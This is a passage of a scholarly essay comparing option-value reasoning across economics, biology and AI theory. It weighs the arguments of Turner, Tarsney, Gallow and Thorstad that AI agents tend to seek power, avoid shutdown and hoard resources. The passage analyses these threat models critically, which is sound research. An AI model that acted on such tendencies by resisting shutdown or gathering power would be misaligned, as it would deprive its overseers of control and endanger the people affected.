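An agent that is easy to please prefers the veto, and one that is hard to please prefers the boost. Tarsney's three conditions allow distributions in which nearly all agents are easy to please and others in which nearly all are hard to please. To predict an agent's choice, we would need to know something about its goals, knowledge the theorems were supposed to make unnecessary.

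The same difficulty affects resources. Whether an agent gains power by spending a year earning money may depend on what else it wanted to do with the year.

The difficulty shrinks as the power at stake grows. Whatever its goal, an agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty could do at least as well as in any other situation. Tarsney shows that coming close to such power would be almost as attractive. He therefore thinks the theorems are more informative about an AI system with a good chance of near-total control than about one of many competing agents, for which pursuing power is risky and means giving up other things.

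An agent can also have power over outcomes without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney imagines a group ordering pizza in which everyone would go along with whatever anyone else suggested. Each person could then get any pizza by suggesting it. Conflict arises when people want different things and are unwilling to defer.

### From what would help to what an agent will do

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), denies that Bostrom's prediction follows from his claim that resources are useful. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money and might fail anyway. A machine whose only goal is to bring someone milk as soon as possible should not stop to gather resources, since this would delay the milk. Sharadin (2024) questions the claim about usefulness, arguing that two accounts of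 what it means to promote a goal both undermine the alarming conclusions.

Gallow grants, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligent agent would have random desires, and asks what it would do. In a single decision between two acts with different expected consequences, it is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more acts, it is somewhat more likely to choose one whose result is predictable. A gamble's expected utility is an average over several outcomes, and averages tend to be middling, so a gamble is less likely than a sure thing to be the best act available. But acquiring new technology or abilities may make the future harder to predict, in which case the agent is somewhat less likely to choose to acquire them.

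Gallow finds another bias when the agent can choose again later. Suppose it sees a different prize each day and the game ends when it takes one. It will probably not take the first prize, because it can wait for whichever of the later ones it likes best. With nine later prizes, this is the nine-in-ten case. Gallow therefore accepts that random agents favour having more choices later, and he also finds that they will often tend to preserve their present desires. (*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues, against Bostrom, that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.)

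Gallow rejects the inference that an agent that favors having more choices will also favor survival or resources. He imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Many plans begin with roulette and only one takes the safe option immediately, so an agent with random desires will probably play. He adds that killing all humans might leave an agent with fewer choices, because people's actions often force decisions on it.

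The roulette result depends on assigning death a random value, like any other outcome, and on treating the value of surviving one round as unrelated to the value of surviving two. An agent with a lasting project would probably value both kinds of survival about equally and death much less, so it would take the safe option. Gallow's example is therefore better evidence against drawing desires at random than against the claim that agents with long-term goals try to survive.

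Gallow and Tarsney also describe outcomes differently. Suppose an agent can paint a wall blue at once, or earn money first and then paint it any colour. In Tarsney's model, the blue wall may be the same outcome either way, so earning the money adds options and removes none. Gallow lets the agent care about how the wall came to be blue. It might dislike earning money, for example, and then the outcomes available after earning it no longer include the blue wall painted at once. Tarsney grants that such preferences would make it impossible to predict a choice with certainty. But he replies that if we know nothing about the agent, it is no more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it, so the overall tendency to seek power might remain.

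Some people have told Gallow that acquiring resources would have few drawbacks for a superintelligent agent. He answers that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so the claim already assumes something about its desires. This seems right about time and effort, but the agent's ability also affects its chance of success, which doesn't depend on what it wants. In the earlier table, reducing the risk of failure from 50% to 20% raises the share of agents that try for nine outcomes from 45% to 72%, with no change in their goals.

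Thorstad adds that even an agent that pursues resources may not pursue them very far. He hopes to receive his salary every month, but he has no interest in ruling the world. Anyone predicting a catastrophe would have to show that many intelligent agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently.

### Whether goals are anything like random

Thorstad also objects to how the argument counts outcomes. Suppose an agent has nine outcomes available if it stays active and one if it shuts down. If its goals are random, it will stay active nine times in ten. Now suppose its designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a place the agent can never leave. Dreamland has 91 harmless states, and in each the agent counts a different number of sheep. The same arithmetic implies that the agent will enter Dreamland 91 times in a hundred.

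Thorstad argues that if this is correct, designers can make a dangerous system harmless by telling it about Dreamland. If it is wrong, it must be because a sensible agent would regard all sheep-counting as much the same, and then we can't infer how an agent will treat shutdown from the fact that shutdown is only one state.

The objection works against arguments that count dissimilar outcomes equally, including the nine-in-ten calculation. It is less effective against Tarsney's result about cases where one set contains another. An agent that stays active could also count sheep, so unless it cares where it counts them, staying active offers everything Dreamland does and more.

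Thorstad also doubts that we can learn anything about a real agent by shuffling its goals. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Most ways of reassigning his values among the kind and criminal things he could do would make him a criminal, but this doesn't mean that he came close to becoming one, because his upbringing didn't assign his values at random. He thinks training could likewise make an AI system's values reliably decent, even if the training was imperfect.

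Turner and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They agree that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but warn that rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard to find. Tarsney says he has given no argument that real systems' goals will be close to random.

The argument then depends on what training produces. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer sooner. It refused and gave good moral reasons, which shows that it could recognise the right answer. But an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how a system would behave during a long task of its own. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis also allows a system to understand morality without being motivated by it.

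Thorstad also discusses a less reassuring experiment, in which researchers trained a simple agent to open chests with keys. The agent acquired the additional goal of collecting keys, and when keys were plentiful, it gathered them and ignored the chests. It had learned to value a resource for its own sake, without having to work out that keys are useful for many purposes. Thorstad thinks such mistakes become less likely as systems grow more capable and train in more varied environments, and he points out that any current language model can explain why hoarding keys is a poor way to open chests.

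## Whether the four fields reached the same result

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* includes a theorem titled "Keeping options open tends to be POWER-seeking and tends to be optimal". Economists also write about "keeping options open" when they discuss wild land and unbuilt factories, but the shared phrase doesn't show that they proved the same thing. Even the two option values in economics differ, though they look more alike than any other pair.

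### The two option values in economics

In a paper written in 1997 and published in 2000, Fisher tried to prove that quasi-option value and the Dixit-Pindyck option value are equivalent. He hoped a proof would let environmental economists use results from finance, including the theory of call options. He argued that neither the ability to postpone a project nor the prospect of learning more has value to a firm without the other.

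Mensink and Requate (2003), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, found flaws in the proof. Traeger later worked out the general relation between the two values. In the letters used earlier for the valley, D is the value of acting now, L is the value of waiting and learning before choosing again, and P is the value of waiting without learning. Let N be the value of never acting. Traeger's definitions are then:

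- Net present value: NPV = D − N
- Quasi-option value: QOV = L − P
- Simple option value: SOV = P − N
- Dixit-Pindyck option value: DPOV = max(D, L) − max(D, N)

His formula connecting them is

DPOV = QOV + SOV − max(NPV, 0) − min(L − D, 0)

The sum QOV + SOV equals L − N, the gain from waiting and learning instead of giving up the project for good. The formula subtracts the NPV, if positive, because the firm could have had that much by investing at once. The last term matters only when investing now is better than waiting, and it keeps the Dixit-Pindyck value from falling below zero.

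The table below shows how the two values can differ. The example is the earlier project, which costs 100 and will turn out to be worth 150 or 70, except that a firm that invests immediately now also earns some income in the first year. In every row, L is 25, P is 10 and N is 0. The top row represents a first-year loss of 15, perhaps from starting before the staff are trained.

| First-year income | NPV of investing now | Quasi-option value | Dixit-Pindyck value | Best choice |
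|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | 15 | 25 | Wait |
| 0 | 10 | 15 | 15 | Wait |
| 6 | 16 | 15 | 9 | Wait |
| 20 | 30 | 15 | 0 | Invest now |

Quasi-option value does not change with the income from investing now, because it compares two firms that both wait, and neither receives that income. The Dixit-Pindyck value compares a firm that may wait with one that must decide now or never. Once investing now is profitable, each extra unit of income reduces this value by one unit, until it reaches zero.

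Fisher's proof has two errors. Dixit and Pindyck's baseline is a firm that must invest now or never, but Fisher also let that firm invest later, without learning anything. This replaces N with P, so the value becomes max(D, L) − max(D, P). He then cancelled D, as if it could not be the larger number in either bracket. With an income of 6, the correct subtraction is 25 − 16 = 9, but cancelling gives 25 − 10 = 15.

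Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004), in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?*, read Fisher more charitably, suggesting that he had tacitly assumed a project that the planner would postpone whether or not she expected to learn. D is then smaller than both L and P, and the cancellation is correct. The top row of the table is such a case. With Fisher's baseline, its Dixit-Pindyck value is 25 − 10 = 15, the same as its quasi-option value. Aslaksen and Synnestvedt also criticised Mensink and Requate for considering only projects that a firm would start at once if it expected no news. According to *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework*, Fisher conceded in a 2005 reply that the two values are equal only in special cases.

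Discounting can make the two values differ even when waiting forgoes no income. In one of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 and is equally likely to bring 4 or nothing, so its NPV is 1. Suppose a year's delay reduces the present value of both the cost and the payoff to 90%. Waiting is then worth 1.35 with learning and 0.9 without it, so quasi-option value is 0.45 but the Dixit-Pindyck value is only 0.35. If delay reduced them to 60%, quasi-option value would still be 0.3, but the firm should invest immediately and the Dixit-Pindyck value would be zero.

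Both effects appear in Pindyck's widget factory, which the finance-framework paper analyses with all prices and costs doubled. Building now is worth $600 and waiting to learn the price is worth $773, so the Dixit-Pindyck value is $173. Quasi-option value is $227. The two differ by $55 (after rounding) because a firm that waits loses a $200 sale but saves $145 by paying for the factory a year later.

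The paper also gives a simple way to calculate quasi-option value in such examples: take the smaller of two averages. In the 150/70 project, a firm that would otherwise have invested avoids a loss of 30 half the time by learning the outcome first, an average of 15. A firm that would otherwise have stayed out gains 50 half the time, an average of 25. Without the information, the firm would do better to invest, so the information is worth 15 to it. In options trading, the first average is the price of a put (a right to sell) and the second is the price of a call (a right to buy).

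The paper is less convincing when it says Hanemann was wrong. He held that quasi-option value is never less than the value of information, and the paper objects that the Dixit-Pindyck value can exceed quasi-option value, as in the top row of the table. But the 25 in that row isn't the value of information. Without news, the firm could still invest next year and expect to gain 10, so the news adds only 15, and Hanemann's claim holds.

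The Dixit-Pindyck value is easier to use for making decisions. If it is positive, the firm should wait, and if it is zero, the firm can follow the usual NPV rule. With quasi-option value, the analyst must add the simple option value before deciding. The finance-framework paper therefore recommends abandoning quasi-option value, which also needs a fixed date for the later decision. Traeger sees a use for both, since quasi-option value measures how much of the gain from waiting comes from learning. The OECD's handbook uses "quasi-option value" to mean what is in effect the Dixit-Pindyck value.

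So economists who agreed about every payoff and probability still measured two different things. Both measures depend on the learn-first inequality, but they compare the patient firm with different alternatives.

### Four different problems

The differences are larger across all four fields. The table describes the typical problem in each.

| | Environmental economics | Finance | Evolutionary biology | AI |
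|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | A planner | A firm | Nobody; natural selection spreads some habits and not others | An agent that plans |
| What is uncertain | What the land will be worth | What the project will be worth | Whether the owner will recover its food | Which goal the agent has |
| What cannot be undone | Development | Spending on the project | Eating the food | Being shut down, or using up a resource |
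| What counts as success | Benefits to society | The value of the firm | More offspring than rivals | The agent's own goal |
| Conclusion | Develop only if the gain outweighs the value of waiting to learn | Invest only when the project is worth well above its cost | Store food if the owner is likely enough to recover it | Most goals favour having more options |

Biology differs most in what counts as success. In the earlier example, a bird gains 1 by storing food while each of its flockmates gains 3 by stealing. A planner in the bird's position would store the food, because 1 is better than nothing. But natural selection within that flock favours the birds that gain 3, so the habit of storing declines even though it benefits every bird that has it. Neither inequality can predict this, because both compare a chooser's results only with what the same chooser would otherwise have had.

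The AI case differs from the others in who is uncertain. The planner and the firm don't yet know something that affects their own choice, but expect to learn it. In Turner and colleagues' theorems, and in Tarsney's, the agent knows its own goal, but the person predicting its behaviour doesn't. The agent may have nothing to learn, and it keeps its options open because its favourite outcome is probably among them.

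Gathering resources and keeping options open can conflict. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's toy universe, the agent knows which regions it cares about and burns the others for energy. Suppose instead that there are two regions, each containing 000, and that the agent will learn tomorrow which one matters to it. If it waits, it can burn the region that doesn't matter and turn the other into 111, for a score of 3. If it guesses and burns a region today, it scores 3 when it guesses right and 0 when it guesses wrong, for an average of 1.5. Option value gives the agent a reason to delay taking resources, much as it gives a planner a reason to delay building a dam, but only while the agent doesn't know its goal.

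### The inequality, its size and the claim about most goals

Whether the fields agree also depends on how strong a claim we compare. The weakest claim is that having more options, or learning before choosing, does no harm under the conditions the proofs assume. Environmental economics, finance and AI theory all rely on it. Biologists can use it too, as in the example of the bird with one spare meal, but Andersson and Krebs did not need it for their inequality about hoarding.

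How much the options are worth depends on different things in each field, so knowing the value in one doesn't let us work it out in another. Quasi-option value in the valley depends on the chance of finding a useful plant. The threshold for a factory depends on volatility and on the income lost by waiting, while a hoarder's depends on the effort of storing food and the chance that others find it. The theorems about AI are even less informative here, because we can't say how much an agent would give up for a larger set of options without knowing its goal.

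Only writers on AI make the third claim, that most goals favour the larger set. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* defines power as an average over possible goals, and this definition works like the learn-first inequality with goals in place of future prices. An agent that had to choose a position before learning its own goal could use this average as a guide, just as a planner uses expected benefits.

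A position that serves most goals better can still be worse on average. Suppose an agent is equally likely to have any of ten goals. Position A serves nine of them better than position B does, each by 1, and B serves the tenth better by 20. Most agents that know their goal will choose A. An agent that doesn't yet know its goal, and can compare the gains in a common unit, should choose B, which is better by 1.1 on average. This can't happen if A offers everything that B does, since no goal would then favour B. But many of the theorems about AI concern pairs of positions where neither offers everything the other does.

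The counting argument also applies to agents that choose badly. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends it to any agent whose choices depend only on the expected utilities of the outcomes, however it uses them. In the earlier example, an agent either shuts down or settles in A or B, and rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. A faulty agent that always picks the lowest reward shuts down in the two assignments where shutdown has the lowest reward, and avoids shutdown in the other four. An agent that seeks the highest reward avoids shutdown exactly as often. Yet extra options can only harm the faulty agent, because it switches to a new option only if that option is worse.

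The claim about most goals is therefore a separate result from the larger-set inequality. Its proof depends on exchanging the rewards of different outcomes, while the inequality depends on a chooser that picks the best option. A person who wants to predict an unknown system needs to know what most goals favour, but a system that already has a goal only needs to work out what would help with that goal. Thorstad's objections to counting goals therefore bear on what people can predict about AI systems and don't affect the inequality.

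### When more options or more information do harm

If the inequality is what most of the fields share, it matters where it stops applying. In each of the following cases, someone is better off with fewer options or less information, so each must break one of the conditions the proofs assume.

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) describes a buyer who values a house at $20,000. He would like to pay $16,000, but the seller knows he would go higher. Suppose she holds out for $19,000, which would leave him a gain of only $1,000. He then makes a binding bet with someone else that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At $19,000 he would now lose $4,000 overall, so he would walk away, and the seller can see this. If she would rather sell at $16,000 than not at all, he gets the house and gains $4,000.

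The bet makes every price above $16,000 worse for the buyer and no price better. It helps him only because the seller responds to it, which breaks the condition that nobody reacts to the options one holds. If she never heard about the bet, she would keep asking for $19,000 and he would lose the house. Schelling calls such a commitment a "needless surrender of flexibility" unless the other side can see and understand it.

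Commitment is also risky. If the buyer and seller bargain by post and each signs a binding offer before the other's letter arrives, there is no sale. The seller might also offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer from the bet, pointing out that she will otherwise sell at $16,000 and the third party will get nothing. Schelling thought real negotiators used the tactic anyway. Union officials stir up their members before wage talks, perhaps to show the employer that the officials would lose their positions if they accepted less. A government whose legislature has fixed its terms can likewise refuse concessions it might otherwise have to make.

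Rival firms and food thieves also respond to what others hold. This usually makes waiting less valuable for a firm, or storing food less valuable for a hoarder, without making it useful to destroy the option. In *Arrow–Fisher–Hanemann–Henry and Dixit–Pindyck Option Values Under Strategic Interactions*, Fujii and Ishikawa (2013) studied both economic option values where several parties respond to one another. According to the finance-framework paper, they found theoretical difficulties with quasi-option value in such settings.

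An extra option can do harm even when nobody else is involved. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, consider a woman who decides in the morning where to have lunch. She wants to eat a vegetarian dish, but she knows that by lunchtime she will crave a hamburger. She may therefore prefer a restaurant that doesn't serve hamburgers. Gul and Pesendorfer represent the value of a menu A as

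U(A) = max over x in A of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in A of v(y)

u measures how good each dish seems in the morning, and v measures how tempting it is at lunchtime. The first maximum determines what she will eat, as a compromise between u and v. The formula then subtracts v for the most tempting dish on the menu, whether or not she eats it.

Suppose u is 10 for the vegetarian dish and 4 for the hamburger, and the vegetarian dish has no temptation value.

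| Temptation value of the hamburger | Vegetarian dish only | Hamburger only | Both on the menu | What she eats if both are available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 10 | Vegetarian dish |
| 3 | 10 | 4 | 7 | Vegetarian dish |
| 8 | 10 | 4 | 4 | Hamburger |

Without temptation, she judges a menu by its best dish, and the larger-set inequality holds. When the hamburger's temptation value is 3, she resists it but loses 3 in the effort, which violates the condition that she loses nothing by having an option she doesn't use. When the value is 8, she gives in and does no better than if the hamburger had been the only dish. This violates the condition that she will later choose well by her morning judgment.

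Gul and Pesendorfer prove that their formula describes a person's preferences exactly when those preferences satisfy four axioms. Three extend the usual axioms of expected utility. The fourth is that if she likes menu A at least as much as menu B, the two combined are no better than A and no worse than B. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini object in *Temptation driven preferences* that the fourth axiom excludes plausible kinds of temptation. Gul and Pesendorfer had already mentioned one, in which temptations accumulate and a combined menu is worse than either of its parts. The two groups disagree about how to model temptation, but both allow that an extra option can do harm.

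Free information can be harmful too, if everyone receives it. Suppose one farmer harvests 100 units of corn in a wet year and none in a dry year, while a farmer in another valley does the reverse. The two kinds of year are equally likely. If they agree in advance to split the harvest, each is certain of 50 units. But if a perfect forecast arrives before they agree, the farmer who will have the corn has no reason to share it, so each faces an even chance of 100 or nothing. If a farmer's wellbeing is the square root of the corn she gets, sharing gives her about 7.1 and the forecast reduces this to 5 on average. Each farmer would give up as much as 25 of her 50 units to delay the forecast until they had agreed to share.

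Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, showed that a community of risk-averse people might pay an expert to keep quiet, even though someone who alone received the same news could profit from it. In his main example, every trader will have 200 units of corn in a good year and 80 in a bad one. A trader who secretly learns that the year will be good can sell his claims to bad-year corn, which only he knows to be worthless, and use the money to buy 133 more units of good-year corn. If everyone learns the same thing, prices adjust at once and all the traders end up with the corn they started with.

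The proof of the learn-first inequality assumes that an informed person can still follow any plan she could have followed without the information. This holds for a farmer who receives the forecast secretly. She can agree to share harvests if hers is going to fail and keep her whole harvest if it isn't, which gives her about 8.5 on average as long as her neighbour suspects nothing. When the forecast is public, she can no longer plan on sharing, even if she ignores the forecast, because her neighbour has heard it too.

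Public information does harm here only because nobody can use it to produce more. Hirshleifer also considered traders who can each invest a unit of corn now to get 2.5 more units next year, but must choose in advance whether they get the extra corn if that year is good or if it is bad. With a forecast, they know which investment to make, and this gain may outweigh the loss of insurance. People who insured one another before the news arrives also keep their protection. *The Two Faces of Information* presents a single model in which public information helps people prepare for trouble on their own but makes it harder for them to share risks. Under some conditions, society is better off without the information even if it is free and accurate.

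This raises a problem for quasi-option value, which treats society as a single planner. The two farmers' total harvest is always 100, so a planner who cared only about the total would consider the forecast harmless. *The value of information in efficient risk-sharing arrangements* (Schlee, 2001) proves a similar result for economies in which people share risks in competitive markets and total demand matches that of one imaginary person who owns all the wealth. Better information leaves that imaginary person indifferent but makes every real person worse off. A government deciding whether to wait for news about a valley should therefore also consider which people might have insured each other before the news came out.

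## How independent the discoveries were

According to Traeger, environmental economists and finance theorists developed their option values independently until 1994, when Dixit and Pindyck's book brought real options to a wide audience. If researchers in all four fields had worked as separately as these two groups, the overlap between their results would be good evidence that the shared idea is easy to find. The evidence would be weaker if they had read one another's work or had all learned from the same earlier source.

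A missing citation is weak evidence that an author didn't know an earlier work. In their 1985 reply to Freeman, Fisher and Hanemann credited quasi-option value only to Arrow and Fisher. In *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (1986), they also credited Henry. Fisher had probably known of Henry's work all along, since both men had papers in the December 1974 issue of the *American Economic Review*. *The irreversibility effect in environmental decisionmaking* lists both papers in its references.

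### The two discoveries of 1974

Arrow and Fisher published their paper in May 1974, having started from a complaint about American studies of pollution. Henry published *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* the same year, and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* that December. The second paper concerns a plan to build a ring road around Paris through public forests. Linnemer's *Man of Merit* (2026) describes how Henry combined theory with detailed case studies of environmental decisions throughout the 1970s, so Henry could easily have met the problem in his own work.

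But Henry knew the American debate that Weisbrod had started, since he criticised Cicchetti and Freeman's proof about option value. The phrase "the economics of irreplaceable assets" had also appeared in the title of a 1972 chapter by Krutilla, Cicchetti, Freeman and Russell. Arrow's co-author, Fisher, belonged to the same group and wrote *The Economics of Environmental Preservation* with Krutilla and Cicchetti in 1972.

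It is less clear whether Henry had seen Arrow and Fisher's paper. Reiling and Anderson cite a page of his first 1974 paper for the suggestion that economists should say "irreversibility effect" rather than "quasi-option value". If Henry made that suggestion, he must have come across the term "quasi-option value", perhaps in a draft. But Reiling and Anderson may mean only that they preferred his term. Most likely, Henry took the next step separately from Arrow and Fisher, but all three had followed the same debate, so the two discoveries were not fully independent.

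### How separate environmental economics and finance were

The two option values began with different problems. Myers was trying to explain why companies borrow so little, and he built on Black and Scholes's work, which had nothing to do with wild land. Fisher wrote in 1997 that people began asking how the two ideas were related only after Dixit and Pindyck's book, or perhaps after articles each had published shortly before it. He saw his attempt to prove the two equivalent as partly a contribution to the history of his field.

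Fisher and Hanemann's 1986 paper supports his memory. Its fifteen references cover environmental economics, public investment, decisions under uncertainty and the ecology of lakes, and none is about financial or real options. Fisher and Hanemann also discuss hysteresis, a word that economists came to use for mines and exporters too, but they took it from the natural sciences. They used it for a polluted lake whose fish do not return when the pollution falls to its old level, because other species have replaced them.

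Traeger's judgement needs a qualification, because Bernanke had connected the two subjects by 1980. He showed that a firm may be right to postpone an irreversible project even when its expected return exceeds its cost, and in a footnote he credited Arrow and Fisher with noticing this "in another context". He then compared the right to build to an American call, a call option that its owner can use at any time until it expires. His reference list includes neither Henry nor any work on option pricing, so he seems to have needed only the basic idea of an option.

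A few environmental economists were also reading investment theory before 1994. In *Information and the Concept of Option Value*, Hanemann distinguished quasi-option value from the option value in Bernanke's paper. Graham-Tomasi's chapter on quasi-option value cites a 1991 article by Michel Demers about firms that learn while they wait to invest. McDonald and Siegel introduced the value of waiting with the example of a canal through the Everglades. Conservation economists used the same kind of example, although this doesn't prove that McDonald and Siegel had read their work.

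Another link between the two literatures is that Arrow contributed to both from the start, although Traeger is right that they grew up largely apart. In 1968, before he helped discover quasi-option value, Arrow studied irreversible investment by a firm that can buy machines but never sell them. If the firm knows that demand will fall, it should stop buying before the fall begins, because it will be stuck with whatever it owns. The model has no uncertainty and therefore no value of learning.

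### Earlier economists on flexibility

Economists had been writing about flexibility since the 1930s. Albert Hart argued that a firm that expects better information should prefer plans it can revise, rather than plan as if its average forecast were certain to come true. In 1942 he warned against merging all of a firm's forecasts into one set of probabilities, because this hides how much the firm will learn before it has to act. Henry found much the same mistake in cost-benefit analysis in 1974. Bernanke credited Hart and Frank Knight with distinguishing ignorance that waiting can reduce from ignorance that it can't, but said economists seldom used the distinction any more.

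George Stigler pointed out in 1939 that a firm usually has to pay for flexibility. Suppose a specialised plant makes 100 units a week for £10 each, but its cost rises to £16 a unit if it makes 50 or 150. A more adaptable plant costs £11 a unit at 100 and £12 at 50 or 150. If the firm always sells 100, it should build the specialised plant. If it is equally likely to sell 50 or 150, the specialised plant costs an average of £1,600 a week and the adaptable one £1,200. If the firm usually sells 100 but sometimes sells 50 or 150, with equal probability, the adaptable plant is cheaper overall when those other weeks make up more than one in five.

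Thomas Marschak and Richard Nelson generalized the idea in 1962. They treated a first decision as flexible if it left good choices open for the second, and argued that this flexibility is worth more when the decision-maker expects to learn more between the two.

Tjalling Koopmans then applied the idea to a person's own tastes. In 1964 he described someone who chooses a set of options today and picks one of them later, when she may want something different. David Kreps worked out in 1979 what such a person's preferences between sets should look like. He assumed that a larger menu is never worse than a smaller one it contains. He also assumed that if adding certain dishes to a menu makes no difference to her, adding them still makes no difference once the menu has grown in other ways. For a finite number of dishes, he proved that her preferences meet these conditions exactly when she could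 be ranking each menu A by a formula of this kind:

V(A) = Σ over s of [max over x in A of U(x, s)]

Each s is a taste she might have by the time she eats, and U(x, s) is the value of dish x to her if she has that taste, multiplied by the probability that she will. Suppose she is equally likely to want fish or beef, and a dish is worth 10 to her if she wants it and 4 if she doesn't. A menu with only one dish is worth 5 + 2 = 7, and a menu with both is worth 5 + 5 = 10.

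If we replace the tastes with an agent's possible goals, this becomes the kind of average that Turner and colleagues use to define power. Koopmans and Kreps had therefore described the structure behind part of the AI argument decades earlier, although they were writing about people who were unsure what they would want later.

Several of these economists knew one another. Arrow and Koopmans were colleagues in the late 1940s at the Cowles Commission, a research institute in Chicago that Thomas Marschak's father Jacob had directed. In 1949 Jacob Marschak wrote about liquidity, or how easily an owner can turn one asset into another. Liquidity is close to the opposite of irreversibility.

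### The theorem that free information never hurts

The other common ancestor is the theorem that free information never makes a lone expected-utility maximiser expect to do worse. In Good's version of 1967, a person has to choose one act a from a finite list and can first look at some evidence, which may turn out in several ways. If P(e) is the probability of finding e, then

Σ over e of [P(e) × max over a of E(u(a) | e)] ≥ max over a of E(u(a))

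The left side is her expected utility if she looks first and then takes the act with the highest expected utility given what she finds. The right side is her expected utility if she chooses now. The inequality holds because she can always ignore what she finds.

Frank Ramsey had proved a version of this in the 1920s, but his note was not published until 1990, so Good could not have read the note in print. This is one of the better cases of independent discovery in the history, although Good could have read later versions such as Savage's.

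In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell asked when one source of information is better than another for everybody. Take the market survey from the 150/70 example, which is right 80% of the time. Suppose a clerk reverses one result in four at random before the firm sees it. The report is then right only 65% of the time, and the firm's best plan averages 11 instead of 17. Whatever her goal, no decision-maker could expect to do better with the clerk's version than with the original, because she could reverse a quarter of the original results at random herself. Blackwell proved the converse, that if everyone can do at least as well with one source as with another, whatever they have to decide, then the second is equivalent to a scrambled version of the first.

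Economists who study option value adopted this framework. *Option Value and Flexibility* models a decision-maker who maximises von Neumann-Morgenstern expected utility and learns from an information source of the kind Blackwell described. It calls this framework standard and traces the literature on learning within it to Arrow and Fisher and to Henry.

Arrow had helped to solve a closely related problem a quarter of a century before his paper with Fisher. In 1949 he, Blackwell and Meyer Girshick published a paper on how long a statistician should go on paying for observations before making a decision. The statistician has to weigh what is lost by waiting against the chance of learning something that would change the decision. The three solved the problem by working backwards from the last possible observation. Bernanke also compared his method with the theories of optimal search and sampling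 that grew out of such work.

### What biologists and economists borrowed from each other

Hoarding in birds evolved independently of economics, but the biologists who study it owe a good deal to economists. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed game theory for economics in their 1944 book, and John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced it to the study of animal conflict in 1973. In 1978, Andersson and Krebs used the same kind of reasoning to ask whether a hoarder would leave more offspring than a thief.

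Foraging theorists also borrowed tools for decisions by a single animal. In 1971 David Rapport used indifference curves, which economists use to represent a shopper's preferences, to predict what a predator would eat. Later researchers gave animals utility functions to represent the risk of starving. Houston and McNamara worked out an animal's best behaviour using dynamic programming, which Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s. This method solves a series of decisions by starting with the last.

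Some economists have in turn studied hoarding by animals. *Surviving Winter*, from the economics department of the University of Michigan, treats hoarding and hibernation as ways for an animal to maximise the number of its surviving offspring by managing its food over time. *On the evolution of hoarding, risk-taking, and wealth distribution* applies a theory of risk-taking to animals that hoard, then examines its implications for human attitudes to risk.

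That theory separates risks that strike individuals one at a time from risks that strike everyone together. If half the members of a family line starve every winter and each survivor leaves two offspring before dying, the line keeps its numbers. If half of winters are hard, and all the members starve in a hard winter and none in a mild one, each animal faces the same risk but the line dies out in the first hard winter. Natural selection can therefore favour hoarding as protection against a shared disaster, even if doing so lowers the average number of offspring.

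These later models are not separate discoveries, because the researchers started with hoarding animals and applied ideas they already had. Andersson and Krebs also borrowed their method, but they have a better claim to independence from economists' work on option value, mainly because they reached a different result, an inequality about thieves that contains no option value.

### What writers on AI took from the other fields

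In his 2008 talk, Omohundro acknowledged that the expected utility theorem behind his argument came from von Neumann and from later work by Robert Aumann and others. He expected a self-improving machine to end up behaving like "a rational economic agent".

He also drew on economics and biology for evidence that pressure makes agents more rational. In a market, people can profit from someone with inconsistent beliefs by offering bets that together guarantee that person a loss. Competing species can likewise exploit one another's mistakes, and natural selection tends to remove those mistakes. His argument uses markets and evolution as premises, so his conclusion doesn't independently confirm what economists and biologists found.

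Omohundro's talk does not mention option value or the economists who studied it. He supports his claim that more resources would help with almost any goal with a single sentence, and he may well have thought it too obvious to need a source. He took more care over an exception to his claim that machines will preserve their goals, and he credited that exception to Carl Shulman. In a conflict, a machine might gain by giving itself a new desire to retaliate and letting its opponent see this. Schelling had made a similar point about commitment half a century earlier.

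Later writers on AI built on earlier work. Bostrom had read Omohundro, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares set out to formalise Omohundro and Bostrom's argument. Turner and colleagues used Markov decision processes, which also go back to Bellman. Tarsney used Good's theorem. Good connects the two subjects. In 1965, two years before he published that theorem, he argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design still better machines, and Omohundro's argument about self-improvement begins from much the same idea.

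### How much the agreement is worth

Each pair of fields has a different history.

| Fields | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental economics and finance | Mostly separate discovery, with shared tools | They began with different problems, but Arrow worked on both kinds of investment and Bernanke connected them by 1980 |
| Environmental economics and biology | Separate discovery of different results | Andersson and Krebs asked about theft, while Arrow and Fisher asked about learning |
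| Finance and biology | Separate discovery at first, then shared tools | Biologists later used utility functions and dynamic programming |
| Environmental economics and AI | Shared tools | Both use expected utility and the theorem about free information |
| Finance and AI | Shared tools, with some direct descent | Omohundro modelled his machines on the rational agents of economics and cited the pressure of markets |
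| Biology and AI | Some direct descent | Omohundro cited natural selection as a pressure towards rationality |

Several discoveries of the same result are weaker evidence that it is easy to find if the discoverers shared tools. Suppose a result is either easy or hard to find without a particular tool. If it is easy, any group that looks for it has a 90% chance of finding it, with or without the tool. If it is hard, a group has a 90% chance with the tool but only a 30% chance without it.

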